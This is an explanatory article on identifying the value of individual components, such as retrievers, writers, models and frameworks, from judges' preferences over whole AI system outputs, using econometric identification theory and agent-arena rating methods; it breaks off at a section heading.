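# Can component-level values be identified from preferences over whole-system outputs?

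## What it means to identify a component's value

A compound AI system combines several components, such as language models, search tools and image generators, to produce a single result. For example, *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatGPT as a language model combined with an image generator, a web browser plugin and other parts. A component is any part that takes an input and produces an output. An intermediate output is what one component passes to another, and the final output is what the whole system delivers. Users typically see only the final output, so when developers ask people which of two results they prefer, the answers are about final outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that these answers do not translate directly into preferences about components.

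The simplest interesting system has two components. A retriever picks out documents relevant to a question, and a writer, which is a language model, uses them to produce a report. A judge reads two reports on the same question and picks the better one, and the developers collect thousands of these judgments. The developers want to know what each component should optimize, that is, which documents the retriever should pick and what the writer should do with them. The judge was not asked about the documents, so the question is when judgments about the reports are enough to determine what each component should optimize, and which extra data help when they are not.

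### Identification and estimation error

The textbook identification problem in economics is similar. Every sale of pig iron depends on both supply and demand, so a record of prices and quantities does not by itself show which of the two has shifted. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces the problem to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve, revealed by shifts in demand.

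Lewbel's definition starts from what unlimited data of the available type would show and the unknown quantity that the investigator wants to learn. A model, meaning a set of assumptions, links them. The quantity is identified if, given the model, only one value of it is compatible with what the data would show. Two values are observationally equivalent if both are compatible with the same data. The definition isn't about AI, but it applies easily here. The data would show how often judges prefer one report to another, for each pair of reports that the developers show them, and the unknown quantity is the value of the retriever.

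Suppose a firm replaces both its retriever and its writer, and in 73.1% of comparisons judges prefer the new system's report to the old system's. Every comparison is between the new pair and the old pair. The new retriever might account for all of the improvement and the new writer for none of it, or the reverse. Both accounts predict 73.1%, so they are observationally equivalent, and the retriever's contribution is not identified.

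Estimation error is a separate problem. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of that 73.1% is about 4.4 percentage points; with 10,000 it is about 0.44. The extra data make the estimated win rate ten times as precise but don't show how much each component contributed to it. Lewbel puts identification before estimation for this reason, because if a quantity is not identified, no estimation method will reliably converge on it, however large the sample.

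Partial identification is a middle ground in which the data rule out some values but leave a range. In Lewbel's example, a survey records only the share of household budgets spent on food. The share spent on clothing can't be determined exactly, but budget shares are never negative and add up to one, so the clothing share can be at most one minus the food share. Similarly, if the firm assumes that neither replacement made the reports worse, the new retriever accounts for between none and all of the improvement. This range depends on the assumption as much as on the judgments.

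### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from win rates to values takes a model of how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each report a value v and makes the chance of preferring report A to report B a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(A) − v(B))))

If two reports have equal values, each is preferred with probability 0.5. If their values differ by 1, the higher-valued report is preferred with probability 1/(1 + 0.368), which is 0.731, and if they differ by 2, the probability is 0.881. The logarithm of the odds recovers the difference, so a probability of 0.731 gives ln(0.731/0.269), which is 1. Unlimited comparisons of two reports therefore identify the difference between their values, if the model is right.

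Judges' preferences may not fit any set of values. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the differences in value A − B, B − C and C − A would each have to be 0.405, the log-odds of 60%, but they must add up to zero. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that in such cases the standard fitting procedure recovers the Bradley-Terry model closest to the judges' actual preference probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that the judges compared more often.

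Even where the model holds, it does not determine the absolute level of the values. Reports worth 3 and 2 differ by 1, as do reports worth 103 and 102, so both pairs give the same preference probability, 0.731. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) draw the standard conclusion for language model training, that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. One can either impose a normalization, such as setting a reference report's value to zero, or treat the scores as purely relative.

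Because the judge always compares two reports on the same question, the free constant can differ between questions, and the data can't show whether a typical report on tax law is worth more than a typical report on gardening. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition for a fixed set of items, which is that the comparisons must connect every item to every other, directly or through a chain. If these links exist but are sparse, the scores are identifiable but harder to estimate. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of comparisons needed to learn the scores depends on connectivity and margin (roughly, how far apart the compared items are in value).

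The unit of value is also a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model in which each comparison contains random noise, partly by assuming that the noise is logistic with scale 1. If the scale is s instead, the formula uses the difference in value divided by s. A difference of 2 with noise of scale 2 therefore gives the same preference probability, 0.731, as a difference of 1 with noise of scale 1, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two. A value difference of 1 thus means one unit of the judges' noise. If two reports differ by 1 for one panel of judges, a second panel with twice as much noise would prefer the better report only 62.2% of the time, and an analyst who kept the scale at 1 would estimate the difference as 0.5.

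Judges without any noise would reveal less than noisy ones. They would pick the better report every time, whether the difference was 0.1 or 10, so their choices would reveal only the order of the reports' values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this observation about comparisons between sequences of actions.

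Bradley-Terry belongs to a large family of econometric models. A discrete choice model gives the probability that someone picks each option from a set. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* gives the examples of a customer choosing among competing products and a student answering a multiple-choice test. A latent class model assumes that the choosers belong to unobserved groups whose members share the same values. This is one response to the complaint in Greene's *Discrete Choice Modeling* that the standard logit model is "insufficiently heterogeneous". A structural model, as Rawat and Rust (2026) use the term in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is an attempt to infer the preferences and beliefs behind people's choices, while a reduced-form model only summarizes the choices.

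### Part value and continuation value

The values so far belong to whole reports. "What the retriever should optimize" could refer to either of two further quantities.

The first is a part value, which is a component's term when the value of the report is written as a sum with one term for each component. In the invented case, a win rate of 73.1% means that the new system's reports are worth 1 more than the old system's. Suppose that the new retriever contributes 0.7 of this and the new writer 0.3. Replacing the old retriever with the new one then improves reports by 0.7, whichever writer it is paired with. Writing the value as a sum is an assumption, though. If the new retriever picks documents that only the new writer can use, the two together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. The excess is an interaction, and there is no obvious way to credit it to one component.

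The second quantity, the continuation value, is the expected value of the final output given one component's output, with the later components unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the retriever can pass on either a set of technical papers or a single overview article. Half the time, the current writer turns the papers into an excellent report worth 3, and half the time into a muddled one worth 1, so the papers have a continuation value of 2. It always turns the overview into a report worth 1.5, so the retriever should pick the papers. If a weaker writer does just as well with the overview but muddles the papers nine times in ten, the continuation value of the papers drops to 1.2. The retriever should then pick the overview, although neither the documents nor the judges' tastes have changed.

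Reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, has long used the same idea. Its Q-function is the expected total reward after a given first action, when a fixed rule determines the actions that follow. *Optimas* (2025) applies this idea to compound systems. It scores a candidate output of one component by running the downstream components on that output and averaging the rewards of the final results.

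Because continuation values are averages, the Bradley-Terry formula can hold exactly for reports and still be slightly off for the documents they are based on. When a judge compares a report based on the papers with one based on the overview, the first wins with probability 0.818 if the writer did well and 0.378 if it did badly, which makes 0.598 overall. Putting the continuation values, 2 and 1.5, into the formula gives 0.622.

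If values simply add up, and the writer's term does not depend on which documents it receives, part values and continuation values rank the retriever's options in the same order. If the values interact, no single part value describes the retriever. Continuation values still exist, but each holds only for a particular writer.

### How much precision a use requires

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the developers want to do. Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless for an application if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result there. For example, it is harmless for a firm that only has to choose between its old system and its new one, because every way of dividing the credit favours the new system.

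A reward can be useful without being fully identified. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that using the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as a stand-in reward preserves the differences in value between policies (rules for choosing actions) but does not identify the true reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that training language models on human comparisons can produce useful behaviour even though the comparisons only partially identify the reward. It also warns against treating such a reward as a measure of welfare.

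Units work the same way. Lewbel calls a normalization "free" when it leaves the quantities of interest unaffected. Fixing the scale is free for someone who wants to predict choices, but an arbitrary scale gives the wrong answer in a study of willingness to pay, where the value is an amount of money. A developer who asks whether a better retriever justifies its computing bill has the same problem, because the retriever's value is measured in units of the judges' noise, which can't be converted to money.

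Replacing a single component is more demanding. Suppose the firm wants to keep its new retriever but return to the old writer, which is cheaper. The table uses invented figures to show four ways of dividing the improvement, assuming that values add.

| Gain from new retriever | Gain from new writer | New system preferred to old | New retriever with old writer preferred to old system |
|---|---|---|---|
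| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| −1 | 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |

The firm has observed the third column but needs the fourth. It would have the same problem if it reused the retriever in another product, where the retriever would feed a writer that produced none of the reports the judges saw.

Economists build structural models largely to make predictions like this. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what would happen under other rates. The quality of such a prediction depends on how well the preferences are identified. Rawat and Rust note that in sequential problems, reward functions that imply identical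 behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour in another, though some predictions about new environments are the same under all of these functions. A retriever's environment includes the writer, so this ambiguity can matter when the writer changes.

An auditor would worry most about the last row of the table. In that row, the new retriever is worse than the old one, perhaps because it misses reliable sources, but the new writer's polish more than makes up for it, so the judges see better reports. Anyone who has to certify the retriever or find which component introduced a fault must be able to rule this case out, and they can't do that by comparing the two complete systems.

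## Choosing bundles of goods: when the value of a whole splits into its parts

Some outputs have visible parts that each come from one component. In an illustrated article, for example, a language model writes the text, an image generator draws the picture, and the judge sees both. The developers observe which of two articles judges prefer and want to know how much the text and the picture each contribute. Economists ask a similar question about bundles, which are sets of goods that a consumer takes together. Their results concern shoppers and firms, so applying them to AI components is an extrapolation. All the numbers in the article examples are invented.

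The value of a two-part output can always be written as

u(text, picture) = v1(text) + v2(picture) + interaction(text, picture)

Suppose that each part is either good or bad, and that the four possible articles have these values:

| | Bad picture | Good picture |
|---|---|---|
| Bad text | 0 | 1 |
| Good text | 1 | 3 |

Better text has no single value here, because it adds 1 to an article's value when the picture is bad and 2 when the picture is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges comparing two articles with the same picture prefer the one with better text 73.1% of the time if the picture is bad and 88.1% of the time if it is good.

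More judgments would not change this. If the developers compare enough of the combinations, their judgments identify every difference in the table, and therefore the interaction, which is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. But they don't determine how to divide the credit for it between the text and the picture. Good text adds 1 when the picture is bad and 2 when the picture is good. Its average value is therefore 1.5 if half of the pictures are good, 1.9 if nine in ten are, and 1.1 if one in ten is. A new image generator can change that average by changing the share of good pictures.

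The language model's goal is still clear in this example because better text always helps. With a larger interaction between text and picture, the goal can depend on the picture. If judges prefer humorous text beside a cartoon and technical text beside a diagram, the language model needs information about the picture to choose which to write.

### The conditions for an additive split

Gérard Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960) and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey's *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964) set out when preferences over wholes can be represented by adding up the values of the parts. The main condition is independence, that preferences over one part must not depend on the others. The cartoon and the diagram violate this condition. With three or more parts, it also covers groups of parts, so the ranking of text-and-picture pairs must not depend on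 the headline. If at least three parts matter and preferences vary continuously, independence is enough for an additive split.

When a whole has two parts, additive values require a further condition, known as double cancellation. Suppose that texts and pictures can each be poor, fair or good. Judges prefer a poor text with a fair picture to a fair text with a poor picture, so the step from poor to fair matters more for pictures. They also prefer a fair text with a good picture to a good text with a fair picture, so the step from fair to good matters more for pictures too. If values add, the judges must then prefer a poor text with a good picture to a good text with a poor picture. If they don't, no additive values fit their preferences, even if they always favour the better text when the pictures are the same.

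When these conditions hold and the options are rich enough (roughly, a small change in one part can always offset a small change in the other), the part values are unique except that one can add a separate constant to each part's values and multiply all the values by the same positive number. It therefore makes sense to say that one improvement to the picture is worth twice as much as some improvement to the text, but not that an article's text is worth more than its picture, because the two constants are arbitrary.

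A ranking of only a few options determines much less. If judges prefer a good text with a bad picture to a bad text with a good picture, improving the text might be worth twice as much as improving the picture, or 20 times as much.

Rankings can also hide an interaction. Changing the 3 in the table to a 2 would make the values add without changing the order of the four articles, so the order alone can't show whether there is an interaction. The win rates are evidence of one, because in any model where the win rate rises with the difference in value, 88.1% must reflect a larger difference than 73.1%. This holds whether or not the noise is logistic, though the exact size of the interaction depends on the logistic formula. The win rates could also differ because judges are half as noisy when the picture is good. Better text would then be worth 1 in both cases and still win 88.1% of the time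 beside a good picture.

The developers can test for additivity directly by comparing two texts beside one picture, then the same two texts beside a different picture, and checking whether the win rate changes. With 100 comparisons for each picture, the gap between 73.1% and 88.1% is about 2.7 standard errors, so they would probably notice it. An interaction of 0.2 instead of 1 would raise the win rate only to 76.9%, and detecting it equally clearly would take about 2,000 comparisons for each picture. Testing double cancellation requires at least three versions of each part. The developers can't run any of these tests if the components always appear together, because they never see one part change alone.

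If the values add, judgments of whole articles are enough to identify the values of the parts, apart from the arbitrary constants. Comparing two texts paired with the same picture gives the difference in the texts' values, whichever picture is used, and pictures can be compared the same way by keeping the text fixed.

### Real interactions and correlated tastes

Developers have less control if they only record what users choose. Suppose a writing tool lets each user keep the generated text, the generated picture, both or neither. *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarity* (Gentzkow, 2007) studies a similar choice in Washington, DC, where residents could read the printed *Washington Post*, its free website, both or neither. Publishers worried that the website was drawing readers away from print.

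The working-paper version, Gentzkow (2006), *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, defines the interaction as the value that print adds for someone who also reads the website minus the value it adds for someone who doesn't, as in the table. In the two-good model, a positive interaction makes the goods complements, so lowering the price of one raises demand for the other. A negative interaction makes them substitutes.

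But people may read both simply because they like news, which makes their tastes for print and for the website correlated. Leaving prices aside, a simple version of the model has four unknowns: the average value of each good, the interaction and the correlation of tastes. The data supply only three independent numbers, the shares of people who read print alone, the website alone and both. Each good's total readership mainly determines its average value, so only the amount of joint reading is left to determine both the interaction and the correlation. Gentzkow points out that the same data could come from nearly perfect substitutes with highly correlated tastes or from nearly perfect complements without highly correlated tastes.

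This ambiguity greatly affected the results. Gentzkow used a survey of 16,179 adults from 2000 to 2003. In a model that treated all consumers as alike, the website increased the print edition's profits by about $11 million a year. Allowing for observed characteristics, such as age and education, reduced the estimated gain to about $5 million. When the model also allowed for unobserved tastes, the website instead reduced the print edition's readership by about 27,000 a day and its profits by $5.5 million a year.

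A writing tool's records have the same problem. Users who keep both the text and the picture may find that each improves the other, or they may just like generated content.

Correlated tastes can also mislead developers who use judges. Suppose that half of the judges value better text and a better picture at 2 each, and the other half care about neither. Values add for every judge. Compared with an article in which both parts are bad, an article with only better text or only a better picture wins 69.0% of the time, and one with both wins 74.1%. If the developers fit a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone, additive values predict 83.3% for both together, so they will wrongly infer a negative interaction of about −0.55. But if they assign judges at random and compare good text with bad text when both articles have a good picture, good text will again win 69.0% of the time, which correctly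 indicates no interaction.

### Exclusion restrictions and repeated choices

Gentzkow used two kinds of extra information to separate the explanations. The first was an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some observed variable affects the value of one good but not the other. Internet access at work makes the website easier to read but should not directly affect the value of a printed newspaper. Other things being equal, people with access at work should read print more often than others if the two are complements, less often if they are substitutes, and equally often if joint reading comes only from a shared taste for news. The study also used fast home connections and internet use for work or education in the same way.

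In a simple regression, website readers were more likely than others to read print. The relationship reversed when Gentzkow used only the variation in website reading that came from the excluded variables. By this estimate, people randomly assigned to read the website would be about 40% less likely to read print, although the simple model makes the exact size unreliable. One objection is that people who like news might choose jobs that come with internet access. Adding detailed controls for occupation and industry made the estimated effect slightly stronger, which is reassuring but can't prove that the restriction holds.

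The second kind of information came from repeated choices. Someone who sees print and the website as complements will tend to read both on some days and neither on others. Someone who loves news but sees them as substitutes will read each often, but usually on different days. Observing two days instead of one raises the number of independent shares from 3 to 15. The argument assumes a person's general tastes stay constant over the period and the remaining daily shocks are unrelated across the two goods. Gentzkow had only limited data of this kind, covering what people had read in the last 24 hours and in the last five weekdays.

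Any estimated interaction also depends on what else is available. Gentzkow imagines that people always combine the printed *Post* with CNN and never combine the website with CNN. Print and the website would then look like strong substitutes even if neither directly affected the other's value. The estimate would correctly predict responses to a price change while CNN existed, but not after it disappeared. By the same reasoning, an interaction between text and pictures may change if the developers replace a third component, such as the one that lays out the page.

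### What later work proves

Gentzkow's estimates rely on specific distributions for tastes and daily shocks. Later papers ask how much of the argument survives without them.

Fox and Lazzati (2017), in *A note on identification of discrete choice models for bundles and binary games*, assume that each good has one excluded variable, which is independent of unobserved tastes given the other observed characteristics. They let the interaction vary in strength, but not in sign, among people with the same observed characteristics. The sign is then easy to identify, even if the excluded variables take only two values. If making good two more attractive leads more people to choose good one, the interaction is positive.

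To identify the average values of the goods and the average interaction, Fox and Lazzati also assume that each excluded variable can take any value, however large or small. Extreme values reveal the tastes of people who would almost always or almost never choose a good. If the strength of the interaction is also independent of tastes for the separate goods, the data identify the full distributions of both. Earlier approaches treated the bundle as another option and needed a third variable to shift its value.

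A variable that affects both goods equally is not enough to identify the joint distribution of tastes. The *Supplement* to Fox and Lazzati's paper (2017) gives an example in which two different distributions produce the same choices at every value of the shared variable, even though the researcher already knows that the interaction is zero. The difficulty of a user's request is a similar variable for an AI system, because an easy request helps both the language model and the image generator. With three or more goods, the supplement's proof no longer allows the interaction to vary between otherwise similar people. It also requires a known bundle that is the best choice whenever adding or dropping any single good would not improve on it. If all the goods are substitutes, the empty bundle has this property.

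The requirement that variables range without limit is hard to meet, but it can be avoided in several ways. Fox and Lazzati also prove a version of their result for variables with a limited range, but it requires a fixed interaction strength and tastes whose distribution is smooth and peaks at zero. *Identification of semiparametric discrete outcome models with bounded covariates* (Kashaev, 2018) shows that a common assumption about one unobserved quantity, such as that it is normally distributed, can replace unlimited variation.

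Allen and Rehbeck (2022), in *Latent complementarity in bundles models*, allow goods to be complements for some people and substitutes for others, and derive bounds on the share of people in each group rather than exact values. Their simplest bounds require only the average demand for each good and a variable with two values that shifts demand, not data on which goods people chose together. Suppose a faster website raises the share of people who read print from 40% to 45%, and speed affects print only through website reading. Print and the website must then be complements for at least 5% of people. The true share could be much higher, since 20% might have started reading print while 15% stopped. The working-paper version, Allen and Rehbeck (2020), *Latent Complementarity in Bundles Models*, shows that richer variation can identify the whole distribution of interactions, again without data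 on joint choices. However, Dunker, Hoderlein and Kaido (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models*, find that the market shares of individual products are not enough to identify every part of their bundle model.

Wang (2023), in *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns*, uses repeated choices and assumes that the distribution of daily shocks stays the same over time, but not that it has a particular shape. People's lasting tastes can be related to the observed variables in any way. For example, people who love news may choose jobs with internet access. The interaction must depend only on observed characteristics, and at least one variable must affect the value of a good without affecting the interaction. Under these assumptions, the data identify the sign of the interaction and put bounds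 on its size. Finding an exact value requires variables with a very wide range and an interaction that is linear in the observed characteristics.

In *Semiparametric Discrete Choice Models for Bundles*, Ouyang and Yang (2024) also allow any correlation between tastes and can work with a single choice per person. They compare people who match on everything that affects good two and the interaction but differ in what affects good one. The observed variables must be independent of tastes, and close matches become scarce when there are many variables.

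### Exclusion restrictions for AI components

For an AI component, an excluded variable would change the quality of one visible part without changing the other part or how well the two fit together. If the language model and the image generator both work directly from the user's request, the image generator's computing budget is a plausible candidate, because it affects the picture and cannot affect the text. Developers can also set the budget at random, which avoids Gentzkow's worry that internet access might be related to a taste for news. However, a larger budget might help the image generator draw pictures that suit the text better, and then it would affect the interaction as well. Lowering the budget can make a picture worthless, but raising it can't make the picture so good that every user keeps it, so developers may learn the sign of the interaction and a range for its size instead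 of an exact value.

Exclusion restrictions are much harder to find when one component uses another's output. Suppose the image generator works from the finished text. A new language model improves the text by 1, and its clearer descriptions improve the picture by 0.5. Judges will value the new article 1.5 more than the old one even if there is no interaction. If the developers treat the change of language model as an excluded variable, they will credit the whole 1.5 to the text. In the writing tool's records, users will keep more pictures after the upgrade, and Fox and Lazzati's test will wrongly indicate that text and pictures are complements.

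The image generator's budget is still a valid excluded variable in this system, because no other component takes the picture as input. This leaves the developers in Gentzkow's position, since his excluded variables all shifted the website and not print. They can learn whether better pictures make users more likely to keep the text, but they have no variable that changes the text alone. If they add a reviewing model that takes the picture as input and sends the text back for revision, they lose the budget as an excluded variable too.

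The retriever and the writer are even harder to value separately because the judges never see the documents. A larger document collection or a better ranking rule can affect the judges' choice only by changing what the writer produces, so no visible part of the report belongs to the retriever alone. Even when both parts are visible, as with text and a picture, keeping the old picture while changing the text only partly solves the problem. It stops the new text from affecting the picture, but the old picture may suit the new text badly, and the judges will then be rating a combination the system would never produce.

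## Rating the models, tools and frameworks inside agents

Developers can avoid such artificial combinations by replacing a whole component and letting the rest of the system respond to the new one. Comparisons of AI agents contain many such replacements, because different agents often share components. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, usually by calling tools such as a search engine. *Agent Arena* (Yekollu, Bohra and colleagues, 2024) treats every agent as a combination of a language model, a set of tools and a framework, which is the software that connects them. In one example, an agent summarizes an earnings report using GPT-4o as the model, a PDF reader as the tool and LangChain as the framework.

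### Votes between whole agents

On the 2024 platform, a user typed in a task and a GPT-4o router chose two agents to attempt it, taking into account their components and their record on similar tasks. The user watched both agents work and then voted for the better one. So users saw some intermediate outputs, which is unusual, but they still voted on each agent as a whole.

The project released about 2,000 of these battles. The battle file in the *Agent Arena* code repository lists the prompt, the two agents and their components, so anyone can refit the ratings. In one battle, a user asked for a day trip from San Francisco to Carmel-by-the-Sea. One agent ran Gemini 1.5 Pro in the CrewAI framework, and the other ran a Mixtral model in LangChain with a Google search tool. The user preferred the second. The first agent's recorded output contains only warnings that it could not log in to Google's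 cloud service, but the vote still counts against both Gemini and CrewAI.

To turn votes into component ratings, the project used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) describe in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. It gives each component a rating and assumes that the value of an agent is the sum:

v(agent) = rating(model) + rating(tools) + rating(framework)

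The ratings are part values, and the difference between two agents' totals determines the win rate in the usual way. To estimate the ratings, the analyst builds a table with one row for each battle and one column for each component. The entry is 1 if only agent B uses the component, −1 if only agent A does and 0 otherwise, so a component that both agents use cancels out. A logistic regression then finds the ratings that best predict the votes. When GPT-4o with Brave Search in LangChain meets Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Wikipedia in LlamaIndex, the row has six non-zero entries, and the vote is evidence about the sum of three rating differences. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually multiply the ratings by 400 and add 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, which doesn't change any prediction.

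Yekollu and colleagues write that their analysis considers how the components interact, but the formula has no interaction term. It only adjusts each component's rating for the other components it appeared with. A simple count of wins doesn't make this adjustment, so it can be misleading. Suppose two models are equally good, but one framework is worth 1 more than the other. If the first model runs in the better framework 80% of the time and the second model only 20% of the time, the first will win about 64% of the battles between them. The regression would correctly rate the two models as equal.

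### Which combinations the data must include

The adjustment only works if the components appear in enough different combinations. Suppose that model M1 always runs in framework F1 and model M2 always runs in framework F2, with the same tools. If the first agent wins 73.1% of their battles, then

(M1 − M2) + (F1 − F2) = 1

and the votes identify only this sum. It is the same problem as replacing a retriever and a writer together.

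Under additivity, one mixed agent, M1 in F2, is enough to separate the model difference from the framework difference. This agent differs from M2 in F2 only in its model, so if it wins 62.2% of their battles, M1 is worth 0.5 more than M2. The remaining 0.5 must be the difference between the frameworks.

In general, the data must meet a rank condition. With 10 models and 5 frameworks, there are 13 independent differences to estimate (9 between models and 4 between frameworks), so the table of battles must have 13 linearly independent rows. One way to check this is to draw a line from each model to every framework it ran in. If the lines connect all 15 components, directly or through one another, and the battles connect all the agents in the same way, the data identify every difference. This takes at least 14 of the 50 possible agents. In Agent Arena, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran both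 in a LlamaIndex agent and in Anthropic's own web page reader, which links the two.

With three kinds of component, connecting them all is no longer enough to identify each one's value. Yekollu and colleagues mention that LangChain and LlamaIndex agents come with their own toolkits. If each framework were only ever used with its own toolkit, developers could run every model in both frameworks and still learn only the combined effect of switching framework and toolkit. They would have to calculate the rank of the table to be sure of noticing this.

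The fitted ratings may not reveal the problem either. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a penalty on large ratings, partly to get a unique solution when the votes allow several. Agent Arena used an L2 penalty, based on the squares of the ratings. In the example without a mixed agent, a small L2 penalty splits the credit equally, so M1 appears to be worth about 0.5 more than M2, and F1 about 0.5 more than F2. Splits of 1 and 0, or −1 and 2, fit the votes just as well. The other common choice Angelopoulos and colleagues mention is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the ratings. It would not produce a unique answer here, because the splits 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0 and 1 all have the same penalty.

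Yekollu and colleagues also rely on the penalty to control for confounding when some components often appear together. The penalty makes the ratings less erratic, but it can't replace missing comparisons. Rare combinations cause a milder version of the same problem. If the mixed agent has only 20 battles, all against M2 in F2, the standard error of the difference between the models is about 0.46, no matter how many thousands of times the two original agents meet.

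Testing for an interaction requires the fourth agent, M2 in F1. Three agents have only two independent differences in value, and the additive model has two unknowns, so it fits them perfectly whether or not it is right. Setting the value of M2 in F2 to zero, the invented example looks like this:

| | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| M2 | 0.5 if values add | 0 |

Suppose battles with the fourth agent show it is worth 1.2 instead of 0.5. M2 is then the better model in F1 and the worse one in F2, so a single rating for each model is misleading. Testing every possible interaction between 10 models and 5 frameworks would require rating all 50 agents.

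If components interact and the analyst fits the additive model anyway, the ratings depend on which combinations were most common. In Agent Arena, the router determined this by picking agents predicted to suit each task. Suppose a finance tool adds 1 to an agent's value on finance questions and subtracts 1 on everything else. If the router uses the tool only for finance questions, its rating will be 1, even though its average value over all tasks is −0.6 if finance makes up a fifth of them. Both agents in a battle attempt the same task, which cancels out the task's difficulty but doesn't correct for this selection. Yekollu and colleagues planned to add a more exploratory routing mode.

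### Drawing components at random

In June 2026, Arena, a company that publishes leaderboards of AI models, launched a redesigned Agent Arena that replaces the router's choices with random ones. Each user works with a single agent, sometimes for hundreds of turns, and Arena measures how the session goes instead of collecting pairwise votes. One week of data covered 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions.

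Arena started with five signals and has since changed several. The table compares their definitions at launch with their status in November 2026, according to the company's help page and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Bash is a program for running text commands on a computer.

| Signal at launch | What it measured | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final approval or disapproval of a task | Now called task completion |
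| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints | Still in use |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted a fix after correcting the agent | Now covers every turn that Arena can judge |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after a failed one | Now called bash reliability; counts failures per command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | Not among the four signals in the index |

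For each signal, Arena estimates the effect of choosing a particular option for a component, such as a particular language model. In the general design, an agent has K components, and Arena draws each one at random, independently of the others. The treatment effect of using option t for component k is

τ(k → t) = E_Q[Y(T_k = t) − Y]

Here T_k is the option a session uses for component k, and Y is the session's outcome. Y(T_k = t) is the outcome the session would have had with option t. Q is a baseline distribution over all the components, and Arena typically makes every option equally likely. The effect is the average change from using option t instead of a random option, while the other components vary as they do in the baseline.

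No session reveals what would have happened with a different component. But because the draws are random and independent, sessions with option t differ from the others only by chance in their users, tasks and remaining components. The effect is therefore equal to a difference between two averages that Arena can observe:

τ(k → t) = E_Q[Y | T_k = t] − E_Q[Y]

Arena may draw some options more often than the baseline does, so it weights session i by

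w_i = product over k of q_k(T_ik) / p_ik(T_ik)

where q is the baseline probability of the option that the session used and p is the probability with which Arena actually drew it. The estimate is the weighted average outcome in sessions with option t minus the weighted average in all sessions:

τ̂(k → t) = Σ_{i: T_ik = t} w_i Y_i / Σ_{i: T_ik = t} w_i − Σ_i w_i Y_i / Σ_i w_i

Arena reports a 95% confidence interval for each estimate and gives recent sessions extra weight.

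### What the average effects leave out

An invented example with two models and two frameworks shows how the calculation works. The entries are success rates.

| | F1 | F2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| M2 | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Average | 70% | 50% | 60% |

With a uniform baseline, the effect of M1 is +5 percentage points and that of M2 is −5. The effects of F1 and F2 are +10 and −10.

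Suppose Arena ran F1 in 80% of sessions. The unweighted success rates would be 56% for M1 and 76% for M2, which reverses the ranking. The weights correct this by counting each F1 session as 0.625 (0.5/0.8) and each F2 session as 2.5 (0.5/0.2). But a firm that uses F1 for 80% of its work would want the unweighted figures. The baseline is part of the effect's definition, so more data can't determine which baseline to use.

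The average effects also don't identify the best combination. A developer who picked the model and the framework with the highest effects would choose M1 in F1, which succeeds 50% of the time, while M2 in F1 succeeds 90% of the time. Because the draws are independent, every combination eventually occurs, so an analyst can estimate each one separately and test for interactions, but this soon takes a lot of data. With 10 models, 5 frameworks and 10 sets of tools, a week of 128,244 sessions would provide only about 256 for each of the 500 combinations. The standard error of a 60% success rate would be about 3 percentage points, and the highest of the 500 estimates would partly reflect luck.

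Interactions in success rates are also different from interactions in Bradley-Terry values. Suppose that a better model and a better framework each add 1 to an agent's value, with no interaction, and the original agent succeeds half the time. If success follows the same logistic formula, either improvement alone raises the success rate to 73.1%, and both together raise it to 88.1%. The first improvement adds 23.1 percentage points and the second adds only 15, which looks like a negative interaction.

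The effects also don't show what a component should do with a particular input, because Arena randomizes the choice of model, not the model's individual search queries or edits. A developer can use the results to decide which model to install, but not which of two search queries the model should have sent. Separate rankings for coding, knowledge work and chat make the averages more specific, but they still compare whole models.

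Random assignment can also lose its advantage if a signal covers only some sessions. The original bash recovery score used only sessions in which a command had failed, and the models affected which sessions those were. Suppose one model makes mistakes only on hard tasks and then needs 3 further commands on average to recover. Another makes mistakes on every task and needs 1 further command on easy tasks and 4 on hard ones. If half the tasks are easy, the second model averages 2.5 and looks better, although it is worse on both kinds of task. Arena changed the score in October 2026, explaining that the old one gave no credit to models that made no mistakes. It had changed the steerability score in September for a similar reason.

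### Which components Arena varies

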